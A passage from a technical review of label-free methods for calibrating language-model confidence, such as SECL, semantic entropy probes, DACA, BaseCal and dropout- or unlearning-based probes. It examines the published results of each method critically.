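SECL first checks for a change in the questions. It adds up how far the entropy of the model's output probabilities exceeds its running average. When the total rises far enough above its lowest point, SECL trains on the next 50 questions. The rule reacts only to rising entropy, so it could miss a shift to questions that the model answers confidently and wrongly.

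The second step computes P(True), the probability of "True" when the model has to judge an answer, for the model's own answer and for several alternatives. The alternatives are the other options in a multiple-choice question, or four answers that the model makes up. Comparing them corrects for the model's habit of affirming whatever it reads. The confidence in answer a is its share of the total,

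P(a)^(1/τ) / Σ P(x)^(1/τ)

where the sum covers the answer and its alternatives, and τ is a temperature. Suppose P(True) is 0.9 for Paris, 0.8 for Lyon and 0.1 for each of three other cities. With τ = 1, Paris gets 0.9/2.0 = 0.45, half of its raw score. With τ = 0.7 it gets 0.51, and with τ = 3 it gets 0.29. (The formula comes from the paper's appendix. The main text leaves out a logarithm, which would cap every confidence at 0.26 for τ = 3 with four alternatives, so that is probably a misprint.)

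The third step trains the model to move its stated confidence halfway towards this value, but by no more than 0.075 at a time. If the stated confidence is 0.90 and the self-judgement is 0.45, the target is 0.825. SECL skips questions on which the two numbers are already close. Training changes only a small set of added weights, and the original model still makes the judgements, so errors in the updates can't affect the judgements.

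Hedna and colleagues tested four small models on a stream of 2,000 questions, 500 each from school mathematics, a general exam, school science and a set of common misconceptions. SECL trained on 6% to 26% of the questions, depending on the model.

| Model | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, self-judgement | ECE, SECL | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, SECL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 | 0.065 | 0.050 | 0.510 | 0.587 |
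| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 | 0.120 | 0.083 | 0.684 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 | 0.141 | 0.056 | 0.558 | 0.548 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 | 0.154 | 0.110 | 0.600 | 0.521 |

SECL cut the ECE by 56% to 78%, to below that of the self-judgements it learned from. But its confidences ranked answers worse than before on three of the four models, and worse than the self-judgements on all four. For Phi, its Brier score was 0.251, while giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's average accuracy would have scored a better 0.223. Much of the gain in ECE therefore seems to come from moving confidences towards that average.

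The gain also depends on the order and number of questions. Reversing the order of the four subjects raised the ECE of Llama 3.1-8B from 0.083 to 0.189, still below the 0.225 of its stated confidence. On a stream of 4,000 questions, Phi was worse calibrated with SECL (ECE 0.259) than without it (0.192).

### How Hedna and colleagues chose the temperature

The temperature τ is 0.7 for Llama 3.2-3B, 1.5 for Gemma and Phi, and 3.0 for Llama 3.1-8B. Hedna and colleagues write only that they fixed it in "preliminary exploratory runs". Their appendix lists the ECE of the self-judgements at five temperatures, and each model's chosen temperature is the one with the lowest ECE.

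Computing an ECE requires correctness labels, so labels almost certainly guided the choice of temperature. They may even have been the test labels, because the ECE listed for each chosen temperature matches the ECE of the self-judgements on the 2,000-question stream. If so, SECL needed labels for setup, though it needs none during use.

The choice of τ matters, but it can't explain the whole improvement. With τ = 1 for every model, the ECE of the self-judgements would have been 0.083, 0.195, 0.180 and 0.161, in the order of the table, each lower than the same model's ECE for stated confidence. With τ = 3, however, Llama 3.2-3B has an ECE of 0.247, against 0.170 for its stated confidence. A user with about 50 labels could probably avoid the worst values of τ.

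A user also needs labels to find out whether a model suits the method. Hedna and colleagues tried a fifth model, Qwen 2.5-3B, whose self-judgements were slightly worse calibrated than its stated confidence at every temperature. They call this a negative control and conclude that SECL needs a model whose self-judgements are better calibrated than its stated confidence.

### Probes that predict semantic entropy

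A probe can learn from the spread of several sampled answers, not only from single agreements. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) drew ten answers to each question, computed their semantic entropy (how widely they spread over different meanings) and split the questions into a high group and a low group. They fitted a linear probe to predict the group from the model's activations on one answer. None of this requires correctness labels, and the fitted probe needs no further sampling. It worked almost as well on activations from before the model began to answer.

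Kossen and colleagues tested whether the probe responds to uncertainty rather than to incidental features of the questions by giving Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's output also fell, although they had fitted it without such passages.

On the question sets used to fit it, the probe detected errors about as well as one fitted to correctness labels. On new sets it did better, with an AUROC 0.02 to 0.11 higher on average, depending on the model and answer length. Kossen and colleagues suggest that entropy is easier to read from a model's activations because it is a property of the model itself, while a probe fitted to labels may learn which topics in the fitting data were hard. This agrees with a later finding by Yax and colleagues that the concentration of a model's answers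 was the part of learned confidence that carried over to new subjects. Drawing ten answers to each new question still worked better than either probe.

The probe outputs the probability that an answer belongs to the high-entropy group, not the probability that it is wrong. The boundary between the groups depends on the questions used for fitting, so an entropy that counts as high among easy questions might count as low among hard ones. BASC-L avoids this problem by predicting agreement, which is already a probability, though not the probability that the answer is right.

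### Training a model on entropy scores

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, train a model to state the probability that its answer is wrong, using targets that come from entropy. They sample several answers to each question, convert them into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and build a table of the similarities between them. The entropy is

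H = −Σ λ ln λ

where the λ are the eigenvalues of the table, scaled to add up to 1. If all K answers mean exactly the same, one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0, so H = 0. If they have nothing in common, each eigenvalue is 1/K and H = ln K. Partly similar answers fall in between, so the method doesn't have to sort them into groups.

The next step uses labels. Jenane and colleagues convert the entropy into a probability with Platt scaling, fitting its slope and constant to held-out answers that GPT-4o-mini had marked right or wrong against a reference. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for stating a number close to that probability, with the full reward for any number within 0.05 of it.

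The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 18,000 trivia and search questions and compared the resulting model with one trained on a Brier-score reward, which uses a correctness label for every question.

| Training | ECE, similar questions | AUROC, similar questions | ECE, school mathematics | AUROC, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.420 | 0.519 | 0.322 | 0.538 |
| Brier-score reward | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
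| Entropy targets | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

The pipeline needs some labels, but a few hundred could be enough, because Platt scaling can work with that many and the ranking comes from entropy alone. The low error on mathematics is more surprising, because a slope and constant fitted to trivia may not suit other subjects. That result comes from one model and one new question set. The Brier score is also a proper score, so longer training might have brought the rival model closer to calibration.

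### When a model repeats the same mistake

BASC and the two entropy methods all treat agreement between samples as a sign of being right, so they fail when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They count an error in the model's preferred answer as self-consistent if 15 further samples all have the same meaning.

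On these errors, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 across four models and two question sets, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. This drop follows almost directly from the definition, since answers that never vary have no entropy. Other methods also got worse, which is more worrying. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75, and probes fitted with correctness labels had 0.75 to 0.86.

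How much this matters depends on how common such errors are. In a pilot study for *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama-3-8B gave ten identical outputs for about 12% of its wrong answers on a reading-comprehension set. The share is much higher for leading models on multiple-choice exams. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that when these models got a question wrong on the American law school admission test, they typically chose the same wrong option five times out of five. Across all questions, they gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 97%, compared with only 35% to 45% for small models.

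Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found an extreme case among older models. GPT-4.1 answered expert-written science questions from GPQA 50 times each. At least 80% of its answers agreed on 77% of the questions, and the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was about as accurate on the same questions, but at that level of agreement it was wrong 36% of the time. Part of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions in the list of options, which would not affect questions without options.

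Tan and colleagues also compared nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. As the models got larger, ordinary errors became much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Suppose a weaker model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong and a stronger one gets 100 wrong, and each repeats the same mistake in every sample on 60 of them. Disagreement between samples can expose 240 of the weaker model's errors but only 40 of the stronger model's. If the stronger model also gives the same right answer every time on 840 questions, 60 of its 900 unanimous answers are wrong, or 6.7%, which is over three times the 2% limit in the earlier cost example.

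Reasoning seems to have a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing anything else about the model. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model. But reasoning also cut the share of problems that the models mostly got wrong from 37% to 14%. Repeated mistakes therefore probably became rarer overall, but made up a larger share of the mistakes that remained.

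Data from Zollo and colleagues support the same conclusion. Across five Qwen3 models, accuracy rose from 46% for the smallest to 74% for the largest, but the root-mean-square calibration error of measured self-consistency also rose, from 0.081 to 0.120. Some of the increase in error may come from how answers were marked. Outside mathematics, they looked for matching text in the answer key, so a correct answer worded differently could be marked wrong each time the model repeated it.

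*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) disputes the cause of these errors. It compared the agreement behind wrong majority answers with what simple random models would produce. For open-weight models, it found little agreement beyond the mechanical effect of picking the most common answer from a batch of samples. This makes a shared hidden bias less likely in those models, but it doesn't help calibration, because a wrong answer that appears in eight of ten samples gets a confidence of 0.8 whatever caused the agreement.

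Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that BASC can only be as good as self-consistency, and may inherit its failures when a model is consistently wrong. They argue that the two tracked each other across the 36 pairs. This defence is fair for mathematics with models of up to 14 billion parameters, but weaker for factual questions, where their own figures show a gap of 0.144.

Hedna and colleagues use an experiment to justify avoiding self-consistency. When they trained Llama 3.2-3B towards self-consistency instead of self-judgement, its ECE rose to 0.432, from 0.170 before training. They explain that a trained model inherits the errors of its target. But measured self-consistency had an ECE of only 0.093 on this model, so inherited errors alone can't explain the result, and something in SECL's training must have made the overconfidence worse. BASC used the same signal without such a large loss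 of calibration. Self-judgement is also vulnerable to repeated mistakes, as the AUROCs for P(True) show, though Tan and colleagues tested it without the comparison to alternatives.

Tan and colleagues propose using a second model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. They therefore had a second model read the first model's answer, fitted a probe to the second model's activations, and combined it with a probe on the first. This raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93, but fitting the probes requires correctness labels. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning* instead trains the model to vary its answers more when it is unsure. That could expose a guess the model happens to repeat, but probably not a false belief it holds firmly.

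## The model before post-training as a reference for confidence

BASC and the entropy methods take their confidence from the same model that wrote the answer, so they miss the same errors it does. DACA and BaseCal instead use the base model it was made from as a reference in place of labels, because base models are often better calibrated. Whether this is a good idea depends on why base models are calibrated, since they aren't trained to be.

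### Why predicting text should calibrate meanings

A base model's next-token probabilities are usually well calibrated. That is enough for a multiple-choice question, where the answer is a single letter, but an open-ended answer can be worded in many ways. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore study calibration at the level of meaning. They group the model's sampled answers by meaning and use the share in the largest group, known as self-consistency, as the confidence score.

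Suppose that on some questions a base model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning, and that this meaning is right only 60% of the time. Training rewards the model for giving a high probability to the text that actually follows, using the log score. A simple adjustment would improve that score. On all these questions, the model could scale down every wording of its favourite answer until the total fell from 0.7 to 0.6, and scale everything else up. The probability of the actual answer would fall by a factor of 6/7 on 60% of the questions and rise by a factor of 4/3 on the other 40%, so the average loss would fall by

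0.6 × ln(6/7) + 0.4 × ln(4/3) ≈ 0.023

If training has gone well, it should already have found an improvement this simple.

The general version multiplies the probability of every wording of the favourite answer by e^t and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The size of the adjustment, t, can be different for each level of confidence C. If the favourite answer is right with frequency A at that level, the average loss changes by

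ln(1 − C + C e^t) − A t

At t = 0 the slope of this curve is C − A. The curve bends upwards, so making no adjustment is best exactly when A = C. With Z equal to 1 when the favourite answer is right, and p(y | x) the probability of the actual answer y to question x, the theorem is

E[Z | C] = C for every C ⇔ no choice of t(C) lowers E[−ln p(y | x)]

The result holds for any model, any population of questions and any way of grouping answers. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which a model is close to calibrated if and only if such adjustments would barely improve it.

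### What is proved and what is conjectured

The theorem doesn't establish whether real models have reached this point. Nakkiran and colleagues need two more steps to establish that, and they have only partial proofs of both.

One step in the argument is the assumption that no easily learned improvement remains after training. This is weaker than assuming the model is as good as it could be, and earlier theoretical work on neural networks gives it some support.

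The other step is that the adjustment is easy to learn. This is less obvious because a model writes one token at a time. Let g be the chance that the answer will have the favourite meaning if a particular token comes next. The adjusted model must multiply that token's probability by 1 − g + g e^t and then rescale. In the Lumière example, lowering the share of answers that mean Paris from 70% to 60% requires e^t ≈ 0.643.

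| First token | g | Factor | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 1 | 0.643 | 0.86 |
| "Lyon" | 0 | 1 | 1.33 |
| "It" | 0.7 | 0.75 | 1 |

The probability of "It" stays the same because the sentence could still lead to either answer, and the adjustment comes later, at "Paris". The model can make the right adjustment only if it can work out, before writing anything, how likely it is to give a Paris-type answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could make the adjustment if it had these probabilities as inputs, so the adjustment is easy to represent, but training might still fail to find it.

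The main claim is therefore a conjecture. A base model should be calibrated about the meanings of its answers if it can predict, from the question alone, how those answers will be distributed, even if it doesn't know which one is right.

Someone without labels can test this condition before relying on a base model. Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small set of added weights to give a model's final answers immediately, with the same frequencies as the model's own sampled answers. They tested five Qwen2.5 base models with three styles of answer on school mathematics problems. Calibration error was low where the added weights could reproduce these frequencies. The weights did poorly, and calibration error was high, when the model reasoned step by step and when the smallest model answered in full sentences. These 15 cases come from one model family, so they are weak evidence that the test works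 elsewhere.

The two-worlds argument still applies. The theorem concerns answers drawn from the population the model was trained on, so a model trained on false textbooks would be calibrated about the answers in those textbooks. To conclude anything about truth, we have to assume that the answer key matches the training text about as often as more text of the same kind would.

### Over 650 tests of three predictions

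Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions, taking up to 10,000 questions from each. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a sentence or, for mathematics only, after reasoning step by step. Each model answered each question 50 times. The combinations of model, question set and answer format gave over 650 evaluations.

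| Model and style | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, short answer or sentence | Calibrated | Nearly all well calibrated |
| Post-trained model, any style | May be miscalibrated | Many miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Base model, step-by-step reasoning | May be miscalibrated | Underconfident on mathematics |

The first result is the most impressive. Even base models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated. The other two predictions are weaker, because the theory gives no reason to expect calibration in those cases but doesn't rule it out. A well-calibrated post-trained model wouldn't have refuted the theory.

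Reasoning breaks the condition because a model usually can't predict its final answer to a hard problem before working through it. This makes the model underconfident. Suppose 60% of its attempts at a typical problem reach the right answer and the rest go wrong in different ways. The most common answer is then right almost every time, but its confidence is only 0.6. On the same school mathematics problems, base models were calibrated when they had to answer immediately.

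### What post-training changes

Reinforcement learning can make a model overconfident even when the reward is perfectly accurate. Suppose a model assigns "Paris" a 60% chance of being right and "Lyon" a 40% chance, and gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. It earns 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 on average if it answers in those proportions, and 0.6 if it always answers "Paris". Training therefore pushes its self-consistency towards 1, while its accuracy on such questions is only 60%.

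Real rewards can make this worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that the reward models used in training on human feedback often give confident responses higher scores, whether or not they are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that this training can teach a model to adjust its confidence to the user's beliefs.

Tests of models released at successive stages of post-training show when calibration worsens. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests versions of Llama-3.1-8B on medical entrance exam questions from MedMCQA. *BaseCal* tests versions of Olmo2-7B on trivia questions.

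| Stage reached | ECE, Llama on MedMCQA | ECE, Olmo2 on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 0.149 | 0.163 |
| Then training on preferred and rejected answers | 0.251 | 0.196 |
| Then reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.252 | 0.212 |

The second stage does more harm than the third in both cases. Nakkiran and colleagues saw a similar pattern in three versions of Mistral-7B, where training on preferences caused significant miscalibration and fine-tuning on examples caused much less. That fits their theory, since fine-tuning uses the same loss as the original training. But an ECE of about 0.15 after fine-tuning alone is already large, possibly because fine-tuning calibrates a model on the examples it uses, which may be very different from medical exam questions.

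Studies disagree about whether base models are calibrated. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports ECEs above 0.3 for every base model it tested on mathematical reasoning, mostly because the models were overconfident, and reinforcement learning made the overconfidence worse. Nakkiran and colleagues would also expect poor calibration on reasoning tasks, but they found base models underconfident there. The two teams may have reached different results because they measured confidence differently. The claim that base models are calibrated is too broad to build a method on, and it is safer to limit it to short answers given without reasoning.

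### DACA: matching confidence where two models agree

Temperature scaling normally needs labels to choose its one number, τ. Luo and colleagues choose it by matching a base model instead, in a method they call Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA). For a question with several options, let p_i be the base model's probability for option i, and q_i(τ) the post-trained model's probability after temperature scaling. DACA picks the τ that minimises the average of

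Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i(τ))

This sum is 0 when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as the difference between them increases. The average covers only questions on which both models give the same option the highest probability.

On questions where the base model and the post-trained model give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong. If the base model's confidence matches its accuracy on these questions, it also matches the post-trained model's accuracy. This is why the base model can come from a different company and be much weaker than the model it calibrates.

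Including questions on which the models disagree makes the post-trained model underconfident. Suppose the base and post-trained models agree on 800 of 1,000 questions, and 640 of those shared answers are right. On the remaining 200, the base model is right 60 times and the post-trained model 120 times. The base model's accuracy is 70%, so if it is calibrated, its average confidence is 0.70. A post-trained model that matched this confidence would be underconfident by 6 percentage points, because its accuracy is 76%.

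Disagreements also distort the temperature. Suppose the base model gives four options probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, while the post-trained model gives 0.97 to the second option and 0.01 to each of the others. No temperature can move the first option above the second, so the closest match is 0.25 for every option, which requires an infinite temperature. Luo and colleagues state that this happens whenever the base model gives the post-trained model's choice less than an equal share. That is true with two options, or when the post-trained model gives the other options equal probabilities, as it does here, but not in general. For example, if the post-trained model's probabilities were 0.55, 0.43, 0.01 and 0.01 and the base model's were 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, the best temperature would be about 3. In practice, though, the temperature did keep climbing when Luo and colleagues fitted it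 only to disagreements.

Leaving out disagreements has a drawback that Luo and colleagues don't discuss. When a stronger model agrees with the base model, the answer is more likely to be right. In the example, the base model could have an average confidence of 0.75 on the 800 agreements and 0.50 on the other 200. Its overall average would still be 0.70, but DACA's target would be 0.75 for answers that are right 80% of the time. The method needs a base model that is calibrated on the agreements in particular, and calibration on all the questions doesn't guarantee that.

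The method works well on multiple-choice exams. On MedMCQA, with Gemma-3-12B as the base model, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 21.23% to 6.99% and its Brier score fell from 0.216 to 0.148. Two smaller base models, from the Llama and Qwen families, reduced the ECE to about 8%. Gemma was the best calibrated of the three and gave the best result.

| Post-trained model and questions | ECE, unadjusted | ECE, DACA | ECE, temperature from labels |
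|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, MMLU | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, MedMCQA | 0.198 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, MathQA | 0.307 | 0.041 | 0.035 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, MathQA | 0.152 | 0.075 | 0.030 |

DACA only appears to beat labels on MMLU. Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each of MMLU's 57 subjects on a small set of questions, so the labelled version had little to learn from. Each subject also has only about 250 test questions, so chance alone accounts for much of an ECE of 0.086. MedMCQA is better evidence that DACA can match labels, although the specialised mathematics model in the last row shows that it sometimes doesn't.

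Luo and colleagues also report that answers above any given confidence threshold are more accurate after DACA. Much of this gain is probably because fewer answers pass the threshold. A single temperature leaves the ranking of answers almost unchanged, so DACA can't do much to separate right answers from wrong ones.

For open-ended questions, they have both models judge whether an answer is correct and match the models' probabilities of "Yes" and "No". This cut the ECE of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 0.310 to 0.052 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The improvement is surprising because Nakkiran and colleagues single out TruthfulQA as a dataset on which they would not expect base models to be calibrated. It doesn't contradict them, though, because judging an answer is a different task from producing one.

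### BaseCal: scoring the answer with the base model

DACA uses the base model only to fit the temperature, as *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) points out. *BaseCal* instead takes the confidence in each new answer from the base model or an imitation of it. This makes *BaseCal* easier to use on open-ended questions.

The first version, BaseCal-ReEval, gives the base model the question and the post-trained model's answer, and reads the probability of each token. For an answer of T tokens, the confidence is the plain average

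C = (1/T) Σ P_base(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

This requires running a second model on every answer. The second version, BaseCal-Proj, avoids most of that extra computation. Both models first process the same unlabelled questions and answers, and a program records their activations in the last layer before the output. The program then fits a linear map, W h + b, that brings the post-trained model's activations h as close as possible to the base model's. For a new answer, the system applies this map and feeds the result to the base model's output layer, which gives approximate base-model probabilities without changing the answer.

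The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct show both how well this can work and how badly it can fail.

| Questions | ECE, own token probability | ECE, BaseCal-Proj | ECE, BaseCal-ReEval | ECE, temperature from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.1725 | 0.0387 | 0.0309 | 0.0226 |
| MMLU | 0.1071 | 0.0336 | 0.0375 | 0.0307 |
| WebQuestions | 0.3832 | 0.2091 | 0.1873 | 0.0930 |
| Natural Questions | 0.4532 | 0.2488 | 0.2462 | 0.0460 |
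| SQuAD | 0.5255 | 0.3134 | 0.2959 | 0.0911 |

On TriviaQA and MMLU, both versions do nearly as well as calibration with labels. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, BaseCal-ReEval removes less than half of the error. Its Brier score is 0.276, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always stating a confidence of 0.5. A temperature fitted to labels scores 0.182.

Part of the reason may be that BaseCal averages probability over tokens, many of which are easy to predict, while Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration in the share of probability that the model puts on a meaning. If an answer has nine tokens with a probability of 0.95 and a name with a probability of 0.2, the average is 0.875, even though the name is the only part that can be wrong. A high average does little harm on easy questions but leaves the model overconfident on hard ones, which is the pattern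 in the table.

When the researchers fitted BaseCal-Proj on one of the four open-ended sets and tested it on another, its average ECE for Llama hardly changed, while the ECE of a temperature fitted to labels rose by 0.089. They conclude that the labelled method overfits to the accuracy of its own dataset. But BaseCal-Proj started from an average ECE of about 0.20 on these sets, and the labelled temperature from about 0.06. The labelled temperature therefore still seems to have had the smaller error on a new dataset, about 0.15 to 0.18 depending on how the researchers took the average.

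Replacing the linear map with a small neural network cut the ECE of Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA from 0.139 to 0.050, but raised that of Llama from 0.039 to 0.153. A user without labels couldn't tell which map to choose. Larger models gave better results within the Qwen2.5 family, where the ECE of BaseCal-ReEval on TriviaQA fell from 0.112 for the 7-billion-parameter version to 0.044 for the 72-billion one.

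### Reasoning models

These methods look least promising for models that reason at length before answering. Zollo and colleagues used base models to score the outputs of the five matching Qwen3 reasoning models, once for the whole response and once for the final answer without the reasoning. They compared the results with self-consistency measured from 100 samples.

| Source of confidence | Root-mean-square calibration error | AUROC |
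|---|---|---|
| Base model, final answer | 0.41 to 0.66 | 0.46 to 0.51 |
| Base model, whole response | 0.22 to 0.33 | 0.34 to 0.43 |
| Self-consistency | 0.08 to 0.14 | 0.81 to 0.85 |

The ranges cover the five models, each averaged over five question sets. An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than right ones, so no temperature could correct these scores.

Zollo and colleagues suggest that long chains of reasoning are too unlike the text a base model has learned to predict. The base models were also sometimes severely underconfident. On school mathematics problems, the final-answer score had a calibration error of 0.81, although the reasoning models were right about 91% of the time, so the base models must have given very low probabilities to mostly correct answers. This would make sense if a base model can't work out the answer from the question in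 one step.

The test covers only scores that a base model gives to another model's output, as in BaseCal-ReEval. It doesn't cover DACA, which uses the base model's own answers and could still be useful for multiple-choice questions. But if the base model answers immediately, its answers will match those of a strong reasoning model mainly on the easier questions, and a temperature fitted to those questions may be wrong for the hard ones.

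### Missing base models and unfamiliar questions

Companies that sell access to their models often keep the base versions private. BaseCal needs the base model's output layer, so it can't be used with those models. DACA can use another company's base model, but it still needs the post-trained model's probabilities for each option, which many services don't return. The substitute base model also has to be good enough to agree with the stronger post-trained model on a reasonable range of questions.

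Even the right base model can give poor results if it is badly calibrated. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) presents a later method, Dual-Align, that comes close to temperature scaling with labels in the paper's tests. However, its theory bounds the calibration error only up to a constant that depends on the base model.

That is most likely to happen on questions unlike the base model's training data. Strictly, the theory applies only to the population a model was trained on. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that the training text is so large and varied that a model behaves as if it had trained on ordinary test questions too, and their results support this for school mathematics and trivia. The argument is much weaker for a hospital's internal cases, a law passed last month or a misconception that most written sources repeat. Users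 are also least likely to have labels for these questions. A few dozen labelled answers from the intended use would at least show whether the base model's confidence is badly wrong there.

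## Making a model uncertain on purpose to train a confidence probe

Unlike DACA and BaseCal, the method of Hager and colleagues doesn't need a base model, but it does need labels for questions the model finds easy. The model makes almost no errors on these questions, so Hager and colleagues damage a copy of it until the copy gets some wrong. They then train a probe to tell the copy's right answers from its wrong ones, and use the probe on the undamaged model. They call the effect of the damage artificial uncertainty.

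### From easy questions to a probe

The method has five steps:

1. Collect easy questions with known answers. Hager and colleagues used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on science and common sense, all of which a smaller model had answered correctly.
2. Copy the model and weaken the copy.
3. Let the weakened copy answer the questions, mark its answers against the key and record its activations.
4. Fit a linear probe that predicts from the activations whether the copy was right.
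5. Use the probe on the original model, whose answers stay exactly as they were.

Suppose a question asks which gas plants take in from the air. The original model always answers "carbon dioxide", so it can only provide examples of right answers. The weakened copy might answer "oxygen", which gives the probe an example of an error. The method assumes that the copy's activations when it fails an easy question resemble the original model's when it fails a hard one.

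A naturally weaker model would also make mistakes, but its activations could be so different that a probe trained on them would not work on the stronger model. The copy therefore has to stay as close to the original as possible.

Training on easy questions is a bigger problem for a confidence probe than for accuracy, because the probe also needs errors in its training data. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that models trained on easy questions sometimes did as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions.

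### Dropout and unlearning

Dropout sets randomly chosen numbers inside a network to zero, normally during training to prevent overfitting. Hager and colleagues apply it to the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, while the copy answers the easy questions. At a rate of 0.16, each number subject to dropout has a 16% chance of becoming zero, and standard dropout multiplies the others by 1/0.84 ≈ 1.19 to keep the expected value the same. The model's weights don't change, so turning dropout off restores the original model.

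Unlearning changes the weights. Ordinary training moves them in the direction that lowers the loss on the right answer, and gradient ascent moves them the opposite way:

θ_new = θ + λ∇ℓ

θ is the weights, λ is the step size and ∇ℓ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If the loss is the log score, lowering the right answer's probability from 0.98 to 0.60 raises the loss from 0.02 to 0.51. The loss has no upper limit, so continuing the process would eventually ruin the model. Hager and colleagues take 600 to 1,000 very small steps and penalise large changes to the weights. They make the copy unlearn 11,679 labelled science questions but none of the common-sense ones, so that it still gives plenty of right answers.

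Unlearning doesn't necessarily make a model uncertain. Gradient ascent only pushes down the probability of the right answer, and the unlearned copy might move all of that probability to a single wrong option. The probe would then learn from an error that the copy makes with full confidence.

The researchers chose gradient ascent after testing it against two other unlearning methods on a 3-billion-parameter model. Changing all the weights cut the calibration error from 0.230 to 0.077, while training only a small set of added weights cut it to 0.169. In the main experiments, they changed all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B but used added weights for the two larger models, so the larger models' results may understate how well unlearning works. Half of the 400 questions in the 3-billion-parameter comparison came from GPQA, so labelled hard questions influenced the design, though anyone using the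 method as published wouldn't have to repeat that comparison.

### How much to weaken the copy

With too little damage the copy makes no mistakes, and with too much its activations no longer resemble the original's. With no labelled hard questions to test on, Hager and colleagues choose the setting h for which the probe's confidences p̂ on easy questions vary most:

h* = argmax Var(p̂)

A probe that gives every easy question 0.99 has a variance of zero, so it ranks lower under the rule than one that gives half of them 0.9 and the other half 0.5, which has a variance of 0.04. For Llama, settings with higher variance also tended to have better Brier scores on held-out GPQA questions. The dropout rates selected under the rule were 0.16 for Llama, 0.14 for Phi-4 and 0.10 for Gemma-3-12B.

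This is encouraging, but Llama's ordinary probe was so overconfident on GPQA that almost anything that lowered its confidence would have helped. A wide spread on easy questions can also mean that the probe assigns low confidence to answers the original model gets right.

### Results on hard questions

Hager and colleagues tested the probes on the 198 GPQA questions and on the science, mathematics and health questions in MMLU-Pro. Three models, two question sets and two points for reading the activations (before or after the answer) made 12 settings. The table gives the Brier score for each setting and, for comparison, a(1 − a), the score from always stating the model's accuracy a as the confidence.

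| Questions and model | Probe reads | a(1 − a) | Ordinary probe | Unlearning | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Llama | Before answer | 0.186 | 0.719 | 0.490 | 0.267 |
| GPQA, Llama | After answer | 0.186 | 0.494 | 0.320 | 0.227 |
| GPQA, Phi-4 | Before answer | 0.247 | 0.312 | 0.314 | 0.300 |
| GPQA, Phi-4 | After answer | 0.247 | 0.396 | 0.323 | 0.292 |
| GPQA, Gemma | Before answer | 0.219 | 0.663 | 0.605 | 0.585 |
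| GPQA, Gemma | After answer | 0.219 | 0.598 | 0.330 | 0.531 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama | Before answer | 0.232 | 0.552 | 0.376 | 0.252 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama | After answer | 0.232 | 0.423 | 0.281 | 0.219 |
| MMLU-Pro, Phi-4 | Before answer | 0.218 | 0.219 | 0.225 | 0.241 |
| MMLU-Pro, Phi-4 | After answer | 0.218 | 0.265 | 0.206 | 0.206 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma | Before answer | 0.249 | 0.453 | 0.409 | 0.365 |
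| MMLU-Pro, Gemma | After answer | 0.249 | 0.387 | 0.269 | 0.301 |

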